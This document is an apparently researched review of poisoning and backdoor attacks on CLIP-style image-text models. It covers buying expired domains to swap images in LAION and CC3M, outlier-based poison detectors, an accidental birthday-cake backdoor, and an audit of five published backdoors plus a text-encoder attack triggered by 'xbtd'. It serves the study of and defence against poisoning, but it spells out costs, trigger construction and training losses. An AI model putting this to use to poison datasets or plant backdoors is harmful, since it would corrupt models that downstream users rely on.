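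Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed. The face datasets fit this pattern, but COYO-700M had a larger expired share than CC3M, which was four years older. COYO's maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some domains lapsed in that time. An attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000 on the day it was released.

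### Counting the people who still download

The attack affects only people who download the images after an attacker buys the domain. To count these people, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. They logged all requests to these domains from August 2022. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received poisoned data.

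The server received about 15 million requests a month, including many from search engines and other crawlers. The researchers counted an internet address as a dataset download only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their six domains, including at least one from each. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. For CC3M, these rules reduced the count from 2,401 internet addresses a month to 64. The monthly minimum in the table is lower than 64, and the paper does not explain the difference.

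The remaining downloads look genuine. Most followed the random order of the dataset's list, which an ordinary crawler would have no reason to do. About 77% of all traffic to the domains carried the browser name that img2dataset uses.

Across all the datasets, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The paper gives the logging period as twelve months in one place and six in another, so the total is hard to convert into a rate. The total is also probably too low, because the rules miss anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses or downloaded only part of a dataset, such as LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of attractive images from LAION-2B-en. But some people who download a dataset never train a model on it.

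### The test on LAION-400M

Carlini and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could poison a model trained on 400 million pairs by replacing images but not their captions. They replaced the images only in their own copy of the dataset. They used OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP's training code, to train one model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, a fairly small vision transformer. They trained it for 32 passes through the data in batches of 3,072 pairs. Because training was so expensive, they tested all the attacks on this one model.

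The first kind of attack targeted ten ImageNet classes whose names each appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains that were for sale. For each class, it replaced the images paired with 1,000 of these captions with copies of one unrelated picture. Buying the domains for all ten classes would have cost at most $1,000 in total. The attack succeeded if the model, choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, assigned the picture to the targeted class.

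The attack succeeded for six of the ten pictures. The 1,000 replaced images were 0.00025% of the dataset (the paper's appendix misprints this as 0.000025%). A pass through the data took about 133,000 batches, so fewer than 1% of them contained any poison for a given picture. The poison count was much larger than the three pairs that sometimes sufficed in CC3M, but the poisoning rate was broadly similar.

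Six successes in ten images give a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83% for the success rate. This interval does not include variation between training runs, which cannot be measured from a single model. Still, six successes are far more than chance would produce, because the researchers had picked images that a normal model would not place in the chosen classes.

The paper does not explain why the other four attacks failed, but the captions may be one reason. Selecting captions that contain a given word also picks up captions that use the word in another sense or mention the object only in passing. Yao and colleagues later found that better-fitting captions made this kind of attack considerably more successful.

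Needing 1,000 suitable captions also limits which classes an attacker can choose. If a word were spread evenly over the 204,000 images that $1,000 could buy, it would have to appear in about one caption in 200. Few words are that common, so the attacker would usually need to find expired websites about the right subject. Carlini and colleagues do not report how many ImageNet classes met their requirement, or whether fewer than 1,000 images would have been enough.

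The second kind of attack targeted the safety filter supplied with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The filter compares an image's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of listed sexual concepts and blocks the image if it is too close to any of them. The researchers chose ten harmless pictures and, for each one, replaced 1,000 images that LAION-400M's list had marked as unsafe, again on domains costing less than $1,000 in total.

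The success rate is above 90% in the paper's main text and 90% in its appendix. With ten pictures, 90% means that nine registered as unsafe, with a confidence interval of about 60% to 98%. This attack may have been easier than the first because a picture only had to come close enough to one concept on the list, whereas to be misclassified in the first test, it had to be closer to the chosen class than to each of 999 others.

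The captions in this test may not have been especially explicit. LAION flagged pairs as unsafe by automatically checking the images, not the text. Schuhmann compared the flags with human judgements on 3,456 pairs and found that only four of the 77 flagged images were unsafe. If the same was true of the images on the lapsed domains, the attack worked even though many of the 1,000 captions for each picture described something harmless.

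The result applies to a filter like Stable Diffusion's built on a newly trained model. An attacker could poison LAION-400M to make such a filter block a particular harmless picture. Changing the dataset cannot affect the filter that people already download with Stable Diffusion, because its encoder has already been trained.

Carlini and colleagues used this method only to attack individual pictures, not to plant a backdoor. They also report no attempt to clean the data after the replacements. A user who searched the downloaded images for duplicates would have found 1,000 copies of each attacked picture. LAION's own duplicate removal would have missed them because it dropped only entries that matched in both address and caption. A user could also recompute the similarity between each image and its caption and compare it with the original value recorded in the list. The new value should usually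 be much lower if an image has been replaced with an unrelated one.

### The search for real attacks

Anyone could have bought these domains for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used them to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images.

For CC3M, they still had the original images for comparison. They checked every domain that hosted more than ten images and found one that fitted the description. A squatter had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more domains, but both had the same owner as before, after a temporary lapse in registration, and their images had only been saved in a new format.

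LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original image files. The researchers compared CLIP embeddings from the dataset's release in November 2021 with those from their own downloads in April and August 2022, and counted an image as changed if the cosine similarity was below 0.99. By August, 183 million images on 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains had changed. They then examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. Some were for sale, others still had their original owners, and none looked malicious.

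This is reasonable evidence that nobody had carried out a large, careless attack by mid-2022, but much weaker evidence against a small one. If an attacker had used ten domains, the researchers would have had about a 0.7% chance of finding any of them by inspecting 3,000 of the 4.2 million domains at random. Their actual chance was better if the attacker had bought domains with many images, because the researchers inspected the largest domains first. The search skipped every domain with ten images or fewer, although a targeted attack on CC3M can work with three pairs.

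The search would also have missed attacks that did not involve a change of owner, such as those by someone who broke into a website or had owned it from the start. An owner could have restored the original images before the researchers downloaded them, and an image altered only slightly might have stayed above the similarity threshold. The search also does not cover anything after August 2022, including the period after the paper made the method widely known.

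### Content hashes

The defence that Carlini and colleagues recommend is old and simple. A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns a file into a short string that changes if any part of the file changes. The dataset's maintainer computes the hash $h_i = H(x_i)$ of each image $x_i$ and publishes it next to the address. A user who later downloads $x_i'$ from that address keeps it only if

$$
H(x_i') = h_i .
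$$

An attacker who buys the domain afterwards cannot in practice produce a different image with the same hash, so this check stops the attack for every image it covers.

The reviewers at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but objected that an attack that works only where standard protection is missing reveals no new kind of weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that the protection was missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Two small face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, did publish hashes but gained little from them, because almost none of the popular download programs checked them. The reviewers were right that the attack revealed nothing new about hashes, but the reply is more relevant to anyone who uses these datasets.

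Users have a practical reason to skip the hash check, since websites constantly resize, crop and re-save their images, and each change alters the hash. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who required a match would have lost about two-thirds of the dataset to prevent an attack that nobody had yet observed. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an image to match one.

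After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes of the images to their datasets. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset that checks images against these hashes. The LAION-400M maintainers made the hashes optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many users care more about accuracy than security.

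Hashes also detect only changes made after someone computes them. Since nobody had kept LAION-400M's original files, its hashes presumably come from a later download. If an attacker had replaced an image before that download, the hash would match the replacement.

*DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image-text pairs with a SHA-256 hash for each image as a "safeguard for data poisoning". Three other web datasets from 2023, MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, were released after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings but did not include hashes.

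### LAION-5B's withdrawal and the position since

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 because David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had found more than 1,000 links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. According to LAION's announcement of the revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, the hashes it had computed because of the poisoning study helped it identify such links (LAION, 2024). Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known illegal images, which LAION could compare with its own hashes without opening any images. It removed 2,236 links and released the new version, with about 5.5 billion pairs, in August 2024.

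According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the revised database contains a hash of each image file along with its address. LAION describes these as MD5 hashes from early 2023, whereas Carlini and colleagues mention SHA-256. MD5 is an older function with a known weakness that lets someone create two files with the same hash. That would help only an attacker who had also supplied the original image. Someone who merely buys a lapsed domain would have to match the hash of another person's image, which is impractical even with MD5.

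LAION says the hashes ensure that no unknown images can enter the dataset when users assemble it, but this is true only if users check them. Older copies of the list are also a risk. Hugging Face, which hosts many public datasets, blocked one copy that a third party had uploaded and directed users to the revised version (*Access to this dataset has been disabled*), but it cannot do anything about copies on private computers.

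People still download these lists. LAION's page for the revised LAION-400M has shown 2,577 downloads in one month. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its smaller subsets, half a million of them in October 2024. These figures count downloads of the lists from Hugging Face. They can't be compared with the ten or more monthly downloads of LAION-400M's images that Carlini and colleagues observed, because someone can download a list many times without downloading the images. Hong and colleagues point out that anyone who wants CommonPool's images has to get them from the original websites. CommonPool's addresses come from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022.

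No count of expired domains in image-text datasets appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. OffSecML's *Practical Poisoning of Web Scale Training Datasets*, an informal check of 10,000 domains in October 2023, concluded that many people could still afford to gain control. The share of LAION-400M on expired domains has probably risen above 0.71% since 2022, because its addresses stay the same while more websites close. The price of controlling 0.01% of the dataset could have risen or fallen, since squatters also buy lapsed domains and ask much more for them than registrars do.

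## An unintended backdoor in Conceptual Captions and a public OpenCLIP model

Carlini and colleagues searched CC3M for signs of deliberate tampering and found no attack. But a model might also learn a backdoor from ordinary web content if enough pages pair the same kind of picture with the same text. When Huang and colleagues ran their detector for poisoned pairs on unmodified CC3M, they found an apparent example, a pattern that nobody is known to have planted. They also found that a public OpenCLIP model responds to the same pattern.

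### A birthday cake that appears 798 times

The images show similar birthday cakes, and all have the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". Huang and colleagues counted 798 of them, which they said was about 0.03% of the dataset. That figure fits the 2.3 million pairs they managed to download (798 is 0.035% of these) better than the full list of 3.3 million (0.024%).

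This is more than an attacker would need, since the patch backdoors in earlier experiments worked with 300 poisoned images or fewer.

The wording of this odd caption suggests a set of stock icons, with one cake for each age. It seems unlikely that anyone wrote it 798 times, and the software that Google used to clean CC3M's captions would explain the repetition. The software removed numbers that modify a noun, so captions about a "number 7 icon" and a "number 8 icon" would have become identical. It also discarded captions that mentioned rare concepts, which favours subjects that appear often on the web. Google's description of the process includes no limit on how many images can share a caption.

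Unlike the poisoned pairs in earlier experiments, the cake images have a caption that appears to be true. The detector also flagged the placeholder pictures that some websites return when an image is no longer available. The table compares the cakes with these placeholders and with two attacks.

| Pattern in the data | Images | Captions | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack | One image, repeated | Many, about one class | No |
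| Patch backdoor | Many, sharing a patch | Many, about one class | Usually not |
| Placeholder pictures | One image, repeated | Many, about unrelated subjects | No |
| Birthday cakes | Many, similar to each other | One, repeated | Apparently yes |

The placeholders look most like the targeted attack, but they should do much less harm. Their captions describe whatever each web page originally showed, so they pull the placeholder's embedding in many directions and largely cancel out, whereas the cake images all pull towards one caption.

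### How a local outlier score finds poisoned pairs

The detector looks at how crowded the area around each training sample is in embedding space. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned samples have unusually sparse neighbourhoods. The simplest of the scores they use is the simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF:

$$
\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}
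$$

Here $q$ is the sample being scored, $NN_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours, and $k\text{-dist}(q)$ is the distance from $q$ to the $k$-th nearest. The score divides $k\text{-dist}(q)$ by the same distance for each neighbour and averages the ratios. If the distance is 0.4 for $q$ and 0.2 for each of its neighbours, the score is 2. A score near 1 means that $q$ lies in an area about as crowded as its neighbours' areas.

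Using a ratio avoids flagging pictures that are unusual but genuine. A photograph of a rare instrument may be far from everything else, but if its nearest neighbours are equally isolated, its score stays near 1.

Poisoned images are probably isolated because they are so rare, even though a backdoor makes triggered images more alike. Huang and colleagues illustrate their method with $k = 16$ nearest neighbours and randomly sampled points. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 10,000 pairs contains one poisoned pair on average, so nearly all of a poisoned image's 16 nearest neighbours must be clean images some distance away. Those clean images have many close neighbours, which gives the poisoned image a high score. A random sample would need about 160,000 pairs to contain 16 poisoned ones on average.

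By the same reasoning, an attacker who added far more poison could create a crowded cluster that this score would miss. The 798 cakes are about 3.5 times as common as poison at a rate of 0.01%, but a random sample would still need about 46,000 pairs to include 16 of them.

Huang and colleagues also use a refined score called dimensionality-aware outlier detection, or DAO:

$$
\text{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\widehat{\text{LID}}(o)}
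$$

The exponent is an estimate of the local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how quickly the number of samples grows as one moves outwards from a point:

$$
\widehat{\text{LID}}(q) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \log\frac{\text{dist}(q,o)}{k\text{-dist}(q)}\right)^{-1}
$$

On a flat surface, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area, so evenly spread points have a dimensionality of about 2. In three dimensions, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight. Using the dimensionality as an exponent therefore converts a ratio of distances into a ratio of densities. A sample with a SLOF of 2 in a region with a dimensionality of 3 has a DAO score of 8, because its surroundings are about eight times as sparse as those of its neighbours.

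Huang and colleagues tested DAO on CC3M poisoned with eight kinds of attack, including visible patches, faint patterns, warping and matched captions. They report that local outlier scores detect backdoors in CLIP-style models easily and accurately, even at poison rates as low as 0.01%. They also report that older methods designed for ordinary classifiers can fail. Many of those methods look for odd samples within a labelled class, but a web dataset has captions instead of classes.

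Even an accurate detector can flag far more clean pairs than poisoned ones. Suppose a detector caught every one of 230 poisoned pairs in CC3M and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 23,000 clean pairs, roughly 100 for each poisoned pair. The dataset's owner could delete all the flagged pairs, since losing 1% of the data does little harm. Determining whether an attack had taken place would be much harder, and would require looking for a repeated pattern among the flagged pairs, as Huang and colleagues did with the cakes.

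Scoring all of CC3M takes less than 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors, or about one GPU-hour. That time can't include training the model that supplies the embeddings, which takes roughly 100 times as much computing. Anyone who has already trained a model can score the data with little extra computing, but getting a clean model then requires training again on the filtered data.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues explain on their study's project page, *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, how the placeholder pictures enter the results. The original image is gone, but its URL still works and now returns a standard picture, which the downloader saves with the old caption. Split-view poisoning can produce image-caption pairs that the detector could not easily distinguish from these placeholder pairs, but a dataset is better off without either kind.

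### Recovering the trigger

To show that the cakes were more than a curiosity, Huang and colleagues had to find out whether a cake pattern could change how a model treats other pictures. They reverse-engineered a trigger from the cake samples, a technique known as trigger inversion. In its usual form, a program searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that specifies where the pattern goes and how strongly it covers the picture underneath. An image $x$ then becomes

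$$
x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p ,
$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The program adjusts $p$ and $m$ until the altered images lie close to the suspected target, in this case the cake caption, and it penalises large masks so that it doesn't just paint over the whole picture.

Huang and colleagues tested the trigger on OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 model by applying it to all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. None of ImageNet's 1,000 classes matches the cake caption, so they added it as an extra class. The model assigned 98.8% of the altered images to that class.

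An unlimited search can find a pattern that fools almost any image model, whether or not the model contains a backdoor. The 98.8% figure is therefore hard to interpret without running the same search for a caption that appears only once in the training data. If that search needed a much larger or stronger pattern, that would be good evidence that repetition had made the model unusually sensitive to cakes. Huang and colleagues recovered one pattern from a model they had trained themselves and another from the OpenCLIP model. A single pattern that worked on both would have been more convincing, because patterns that exploit a quirk of one model often fail on another.

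### From CC3M to a model trained on CC12M

Huang and colleagues conclude that the OpenCLIP model learned the backdoor in CC3M during training. But that model was trained on CC12M, not CC3M, so the link between the 798 pairs and the 98.8% figure is indirect.

Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual 12M*, built CC12M, the larger dataset, by loosening CC3M's separate filters for images and text, so most pictures that qualified for CC3M should also have qualified for CC12M if they were still online. They removed CC3M's images from CC12M for their own experiments, which suggests that the two datasets overlap. Many of the cakes are therefore plausibly in both.

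The captions of the cakes in CC12M would probably differ, however, because Changpinyo and colleagues replaced people's names but left numbers in place. There may be hundreds of slightly different captions, each with its own number. Their embeddings would still be similar, and the earlier experiments suggest that varied captions on one subject work at least as well as a single repeated caption.

If CC12M contains only the same 798 cakes, they make up 0.006% of its 12.4 million pairs, which would be a lower rate than most researchers have used to plant a backdoor deliberately. But CC12M may well contain more cakes, since its filters were looser, and someone would have to count them to know what rate was enough to create the backdoor.

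The usual tests would not have revealed the backdoor to anyone who downloaded this model, because the standard benchmark, ImageNet, has neither the trigger (the cake pattern) in its images nor the target (the caption) among its classes. Huang and colleagues found the problem only because they started from the training data. Outsiders cannot do this for a model like OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is secret.

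This backdoor probably matters little in practice. Someone who hasn't poisoned any training data could add the pattern to a picture to make an automated filter classify the picture as a birthday cake. But the model's weights are public, so the same person could design a pattern to fool the model directly and choose a more useful target.

### Backdoor, shortcut or correct answer

A shortcut is a feature that usually predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the answer is about. A model might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass they stand on, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Shortcuts and backdoors both arise when a model learns to associate a feature with a description. A backdoor is more extreme because its trigger overrides nearly everything else in the picture, whereas grass in a photograph of a car does not usually make the model label the car as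 a cow.

By that standard, the cake pattern behaves like a backdoor, since it overrode the contents of almost every ImageNet picture. But if the recovered pattern looks like a cake, an altered photograph of a dog contains both a dog and a cake. The model has to choose one label, so choosing the cake isn't an outright mistake. A checkerboard patch avoids this ambiguity because it has nothing to do with bananas or basketballs. The case for calling the cake pattern a backdoor is stronger if the pattern is small and doesn't look much like a cake.

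The most direct test would be to retrain the same model without the cake pairs and search for a trigger again. If an equally small pattern still worked, the repeated cake pairs would not be the cause.

This is plausible. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts to most known backdoor attacks in models trained in the standard way on data with no injected poison. It gives examples from the image classifiers VGG16 and DenseNet-161 and from a language model. The paper compares backdoors to software vulnerabilities, which exist whether or not someone planted them. On this broad definition, almost any model has natural backdoors, and the cake case stands out mainly because researchers found a specific group of training pairs that could explain it.

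*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) uses the term differently. There, "natural" describes the trigger, an everyday object that already appears in many pictures in a large dataset. The study looks for suitable objects and then trains models to misclassify pictures that contain them. This allows researchers to study physical triggers without taking thousands of new photographs. The link between the object and the wrong label is still deliberate, so the study is not evidence that web data contains accidental backdoors.

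### A later case in OpenAI's CLIP

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a "natural backdoor feature" in the text encoder of OpenAI's official CLIP. The paper develops a detector for text encoders that an attacker has deliberately backdoored. The detector inserts an artificial vector at the start of many different sentences and adjusts the vector until it overrides the rest of the text, as a planted trigger does. This search also succeeded on encoders that nobody had attacked. When given the vector found in OpenAI's encoder, an image generator produced nearly the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt described.

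Wang and colleagues attribute this to a general weakness of the model, like the one that lets a single pattern fool an image classifier on almost any input, and do not trace it to repeated captions. The vector may not correspond to any word, so a user might not be able to type it into a search box, whereas anyone can paste a pattern onto a picture.

To separate natural features from planted ones, they measured how the detector's loss changes when the vector moves slightly. The loss formed a smooth, symmetrical bowl around a planted trigger, probably because that area had been deliberately shaped during training, and was irregular around a natural feature. This test helped but was not reliable for CLIP. Assuming equal numbers of attacked and unattacked encoders, the reported precision and recall imply that the detector still flagged about 13% of the unattacked CLIP encoders. It flagged none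 of the unattacked SigLIP encoders but missed about a fifth of the backdoored ones.

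## The same backdoored model in different uses: classification, search and ranking

Researchers usually test a backdoor in the task it was designed for, but people who download a CLIP-style model may use it for something else. Xiang and colleagues studied how much this matters in an audit called DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation). They reproduced five published backdoors, froze each model and tested it in several uses, so differences between one model's scores cannot come from retraining.

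Three of the five attacks put the trigger in the image: Carlini and Terzis's patch, the BadCLIP attack by Liang and colleagues, and BadEncoder, an earlier attack that fine-tunes a pretrained image encoder. ToxicTextCLIP puts the trigger in the text. The other BadCLIP attack, by Bai and colleagues, hides the backdoor in learned prompts.

### What each use reads

A linear probe, like any other classifier trained on image features, uses only the image embeddings. Zero-shot classification and retrieval use the similarities between image and text embeddings, as do two further uses in the audit, reranking and selection. In reranking, the model sorts a short list from another system by similarity to the query. In selection, it picks one image from a small group, such as several pictures that an image generator made for the same prompt.

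Some attacks are impossible in some uses of the model. A user cannot type a checkerboard patch into a text search box or enter a nonsense word into a classifier that accepts only images. Xiang and colleagues mark these combinations "not applicable" instead of giving them a score of zero, which would wrongly suggest that the model had resisted the attack.

Most of the tests used CIFAR-10. The reranking column shows how much the trigger changed the share of queries for which the attacker's target ranked first.

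| Attack | Zero-shot classification | Classifier on image features | Image-text retrieval | Text reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 | not applicable |
| Liang and colleagues | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 | not applicable |
| Carlini and Terzis | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 | not applicable |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | not applicable | 0.0009 | −0.025 |
| Bai and colleagues | 0.0973 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 | not applicable |

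The three image attacks succeeded almost every time in both kinds of classification and almost never in retrieval. Xiang and colleagues conclude that these backdoors are a danger where a system uses image embeddings, but that this is little evidence of a danger to searches with text queries.

However, by their own description, zero-shot classification uses image-text similarity, just as retrieval does. The same output therefore gave a score of nearly 1 in one test and 0.0001 in the other, so the difference must come from where the trigger was or what counted as a success.

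### Whether the search contained a trigger

In an image search, the trigger can be in the query image or in an image in the searched collection. Xiang and colleagues do not report doing either to obtain the 0.0001 scores. In their COCO search tests, which they describe in more detail, the trigger appears only in the text.

The COCO results also suggest that the image attacks were never activated. Every reported change in retrieval and reranking is exactly zero for the three image attacks and Bai and colleagues' attack. Even a meaningless extra word in the query would normally shift a few results, so the "triggered" and clean searches were probably identical.

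The CIFAR-10 scores fit this explanation. A clean model scored 0.0013 on what appears to be the same retrieval measure, higher than the 0.0001 of the three backdoored models. If no picture carried the trigger, the low scores show only that the backdoors stayed dormant, as intended, and under the audit's rules these results should be marked "not applicable".

Tests that included the trigger gave very different results. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) backdoored the same type of model, also starting from OpenAI's weights, with about 2,000 poisoned pairs among 400,000. They then queried it with triggered COCO pictures and counted how often the attacker's target was among the first five captions returned.

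| Trigger | Success in ImageNet classification | Target in the top five captions on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 89.9% | 85.6% |
| Striped patch | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Blended noise | 50.9% | 59.9% |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | 95.0% | 96.8% |

The triggers that worked well in classification also worked well in search. This agrees with Ishmam and Thomas's finding that adding their patch to a query image retrieved a caption about the attacker's class roughly nine times in ten.

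A backdoor can still work much more often in one use than in the other. Singh and colleagues developed a cleaning method that pushes a model's embeddings away from those of the poisoned version while continuing ordinary training on clean pairs. After cleaning, a trigger of faint triangles worked on 15.9% of pictures in classification but 91.5% in search. The search test was more lenient, since the target could appear anywhere in the top five. Even so, an owner who tested this model only in classification could have found a modest problem and missed a serious one in search. This supports Xiang and colleagues' argument that success or failure in one use does not establish the same result in others.

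All these searches started from a triggered picture. Someone who uploads a triggered picture to a collection would care about the opposite direction, in which other people search with ordinary text. Let $x'$ be the triggered picture, $t^*$ a description of the attacker's class and $s$ the cosine similarity. Zero-shot classification gives the picture the attacker's label if

$$
s(x', t^*) > s(x', t_j) \quad \text{for every other class description } t_j ,
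$$

whereas a search for $t^*$ puts the picture first if

$$
s(x', t^*) > s(x_i, t^*) \quad \text{for every other picture } x_i .
$$

A model can misclassify a triggered picture as the target without ranking it near the top of a search for the target. Suppose a triggered dog picture has a similarity of 0.25 to "a photo of a banana" and 0.20 to "a photo of a dog". The model labels it a banana. If real banana pictures have similarities of about 0.28 to the same banana text, the dog picture appears below all of them in a search for bananas, though probably above most other pictures. Its rank therefore depends on how many real banana pictures the collection contains. Neither Xiang and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues report testing this.

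### Swapping the encoders

This audit included the encoder swap that traced Carlini and Terzis's backdoor to the image encoder. The swap is more informative than the retrieval scores, and Xiang and colleagues also ran it on three of the other attacks.

| Attack | Both clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.0988 | 0.9998 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 |
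| Liang and colleagues | 0.0992 | 0.9993 | 0.0994 | 0.9994 |
| Carlini and Terzis | 0.0991 | 0.9999 | 0.0994 | 1.0000 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |

For the image attacks, the score is the share of triggered pictures that receive the attacker's label, which is about 0.10 by chance. The share of the attack's effect that the image encoder can produce alone is

$$
\frac{a_{\text{image}} - a_{\text{clean}}}{a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{clean}}} ,
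$$

where each $a$ is a score from the table. For Liang and colleagues' attack, this is $(0.9993 - 0.0992)/(0.9994 - 0.0992)$, or 99.99%. That attack fits its patch to captions as well as photographs, so the text encoder might have been expected to play some part, but the poisoned text encoder had no noticeable effect alone.

The swap works because all the models started from OpenAI's weights and still represent pictures and words in roughly the same way. Models trained separately from scratch cannot exchange encoders. Rotating all of a model's image and text embeddings together leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so training doesn't push two separate models to represent dogs with the same direction. The test therefore cannot be applied directly to the models in Carlini and Terzis's original experiments, where zero-shot classification and linear probes sometimes gave conflicting results.

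The near-perfect scores also come from an easy setting. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the attacker's label has to outscore only nine others, compared with 999 on ImageNet. Three repeated runs gave almost identical results, but they all began with the same pretrained weights. The audit shows where a strong backdoor is in a fine-tuned model, but not that a few poisoned pairs in a web crawl would produce one as strong.

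### The re-test of ToxicTextCLIP

ToxicTextCLIP's swap scores differ by at most 0.0004, so they show no effect that could be attributed to either encoder. Xiang and colleagues take this as evidence that poisoning captions does not give an attacker control of the text encoder, but the scores could also be this close because their reproduction barely planted the backdoor.

The reproduction's Hit@5 was only 7.5%. In the original CC3M experiments by Yao and colleagues, the trigger word scored nearly 99%, and an unpoisoned model scored 2.64%. The best of seven other settings in the reproduction, with twice the poison and twice as many passes through the data, reached 21.5%. Too little poison is unlikely to explain the low scores, since these settings' poison rates of 0.1% to 0.3% were at least ten times the original rate for the trigger word. The starting point is a more likely reason, because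 Yao and colleagues trained from scratch, while the audit had to change a finished model whose text embeddings were already settled.

The reranking test also left the attack almost no room to succeed, because the target already came first 98.5% of the time with an ordinary query. The trigger could have raised that rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, but the rate fell to 96.0%. In a separate test of whether the trigger promoted the target in retrieval, the trigger had the opposite effect in six of the eight settings, lowering the target's first-place rate by up to 42 points.

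Yao and colleagues' own searches of COCO pictures are direct evidence that poisoned captions can affect a model trained from scratch. The audit shows that this result may not carry over to fine-tuning, a narrower conclusion than Xiang and colleagues draw.

### An attack that needs its own prompts

Bai and colleagues leave CLIP's weights unchanged. They train a small network that generates part of the text prompt from each picture, and alongside it they train a faint image pattern that makes the network favour the attacker's class. Without this network, the model is ordinary CLIP, so the attack's low scores in zero-shot classification and retrieval are expected.

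Xiang and colleagues confirmed this by removing one part at a time. The attack succeeded every time with both the malicious prompts and the image pattern. It succeeded 10.02% of the time with the prompts alone and 9.98% with the pattern alone, close to the 10.19% for a clean set-up.

The score of 1.0000 for a classifier on image features is therefore misleading, because a classifier that uses only embeddings from an unchanged image encoder would not involve the malicious prompts. The score probably comes from the attack's own prompt-and-pattern test, since the audit elsewhere describes the same score as the result of that test.

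With the prompts in place, the attack also works in search. Bai and colleagues report a 98.3% success rate on Flickr30k for queries using pictures that contain the trigger. The attack generalises to new classes only if the prompts change with the picture. With fixed prompts, it succeeded 95.3% of the time on the classes used in training but 2.2% on new ones. With prompts that changed with the picture, it succeeded about 99% of the time on both.

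### BadTextTower: a backdoor in the text encoder

Xiang and colleagues also built their own attack, BadTextTower, whose trigger is the nonsense word "xbtd". Adding the trigger to a query about cars makes it behave like a query about aeroplanes. The attacker trains only the text encoder and then distributes the altered model, so the attack requires control of training.

The training objective has three aims: to redirect the triggered query, to preserve ordinary behaviour and to keep the trigger from attracting unrelated pictures. Part of the first aim is the loss

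$$
\max\left(0,\; m + \cos(u', u_{\text{car}}) - \cos(u', u_{\text{plane}})\right),
$$

where $u'$ is the embedding of the triggered car description and $u_{\text{car}}$ and $u_{\text{plane}}$ are those of the ordinary descriptions. The loss reaches zero only when the triggered description is closer to "aeroplane" than to "car" by at least the margin $m$.

The main result is a "query hijack rate" of 0.991, which is a share of pictures rather than queries. The researchers added the trigger to the car description and left the other nine CIFAR-10 descriptions unchanged. The model then matched 99.1% of aeroplane pictures to the car description. With a clean text encoder, the figure was 0.1%, whichever image encoder they used.

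The COCO search test is closer to real use. The researchers ran 200 queries about cars on a collection of 5,000 pictures, 250 of which showed aeroplanes. Adding "xbtd" to the queries raised the share with an aeroplane in the top five results from 0% to 100%, and the share with one in first place from 0% to 52.5%. For one query, the highest-ranked aeroplane moved from position 886 to first.

In a selection test, the model chose one image from each group of six generated images, one of which showed an aeroplane. The trigger raised the share of groups in which the model chose the aeroplane from 24.8% to 100%. A rate of 24.8% is oddly high for a clean model looking for a car, as random choice would give only 16.7%. Many groups may have contained no car, so this test is weaker evidence that the trigger can override a correct answer.

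The backdoor had almost no effect in image-only use, with a score of 0.0017, because the attacker never changed the image encoder and an image-only classifier never receives the trigger word.

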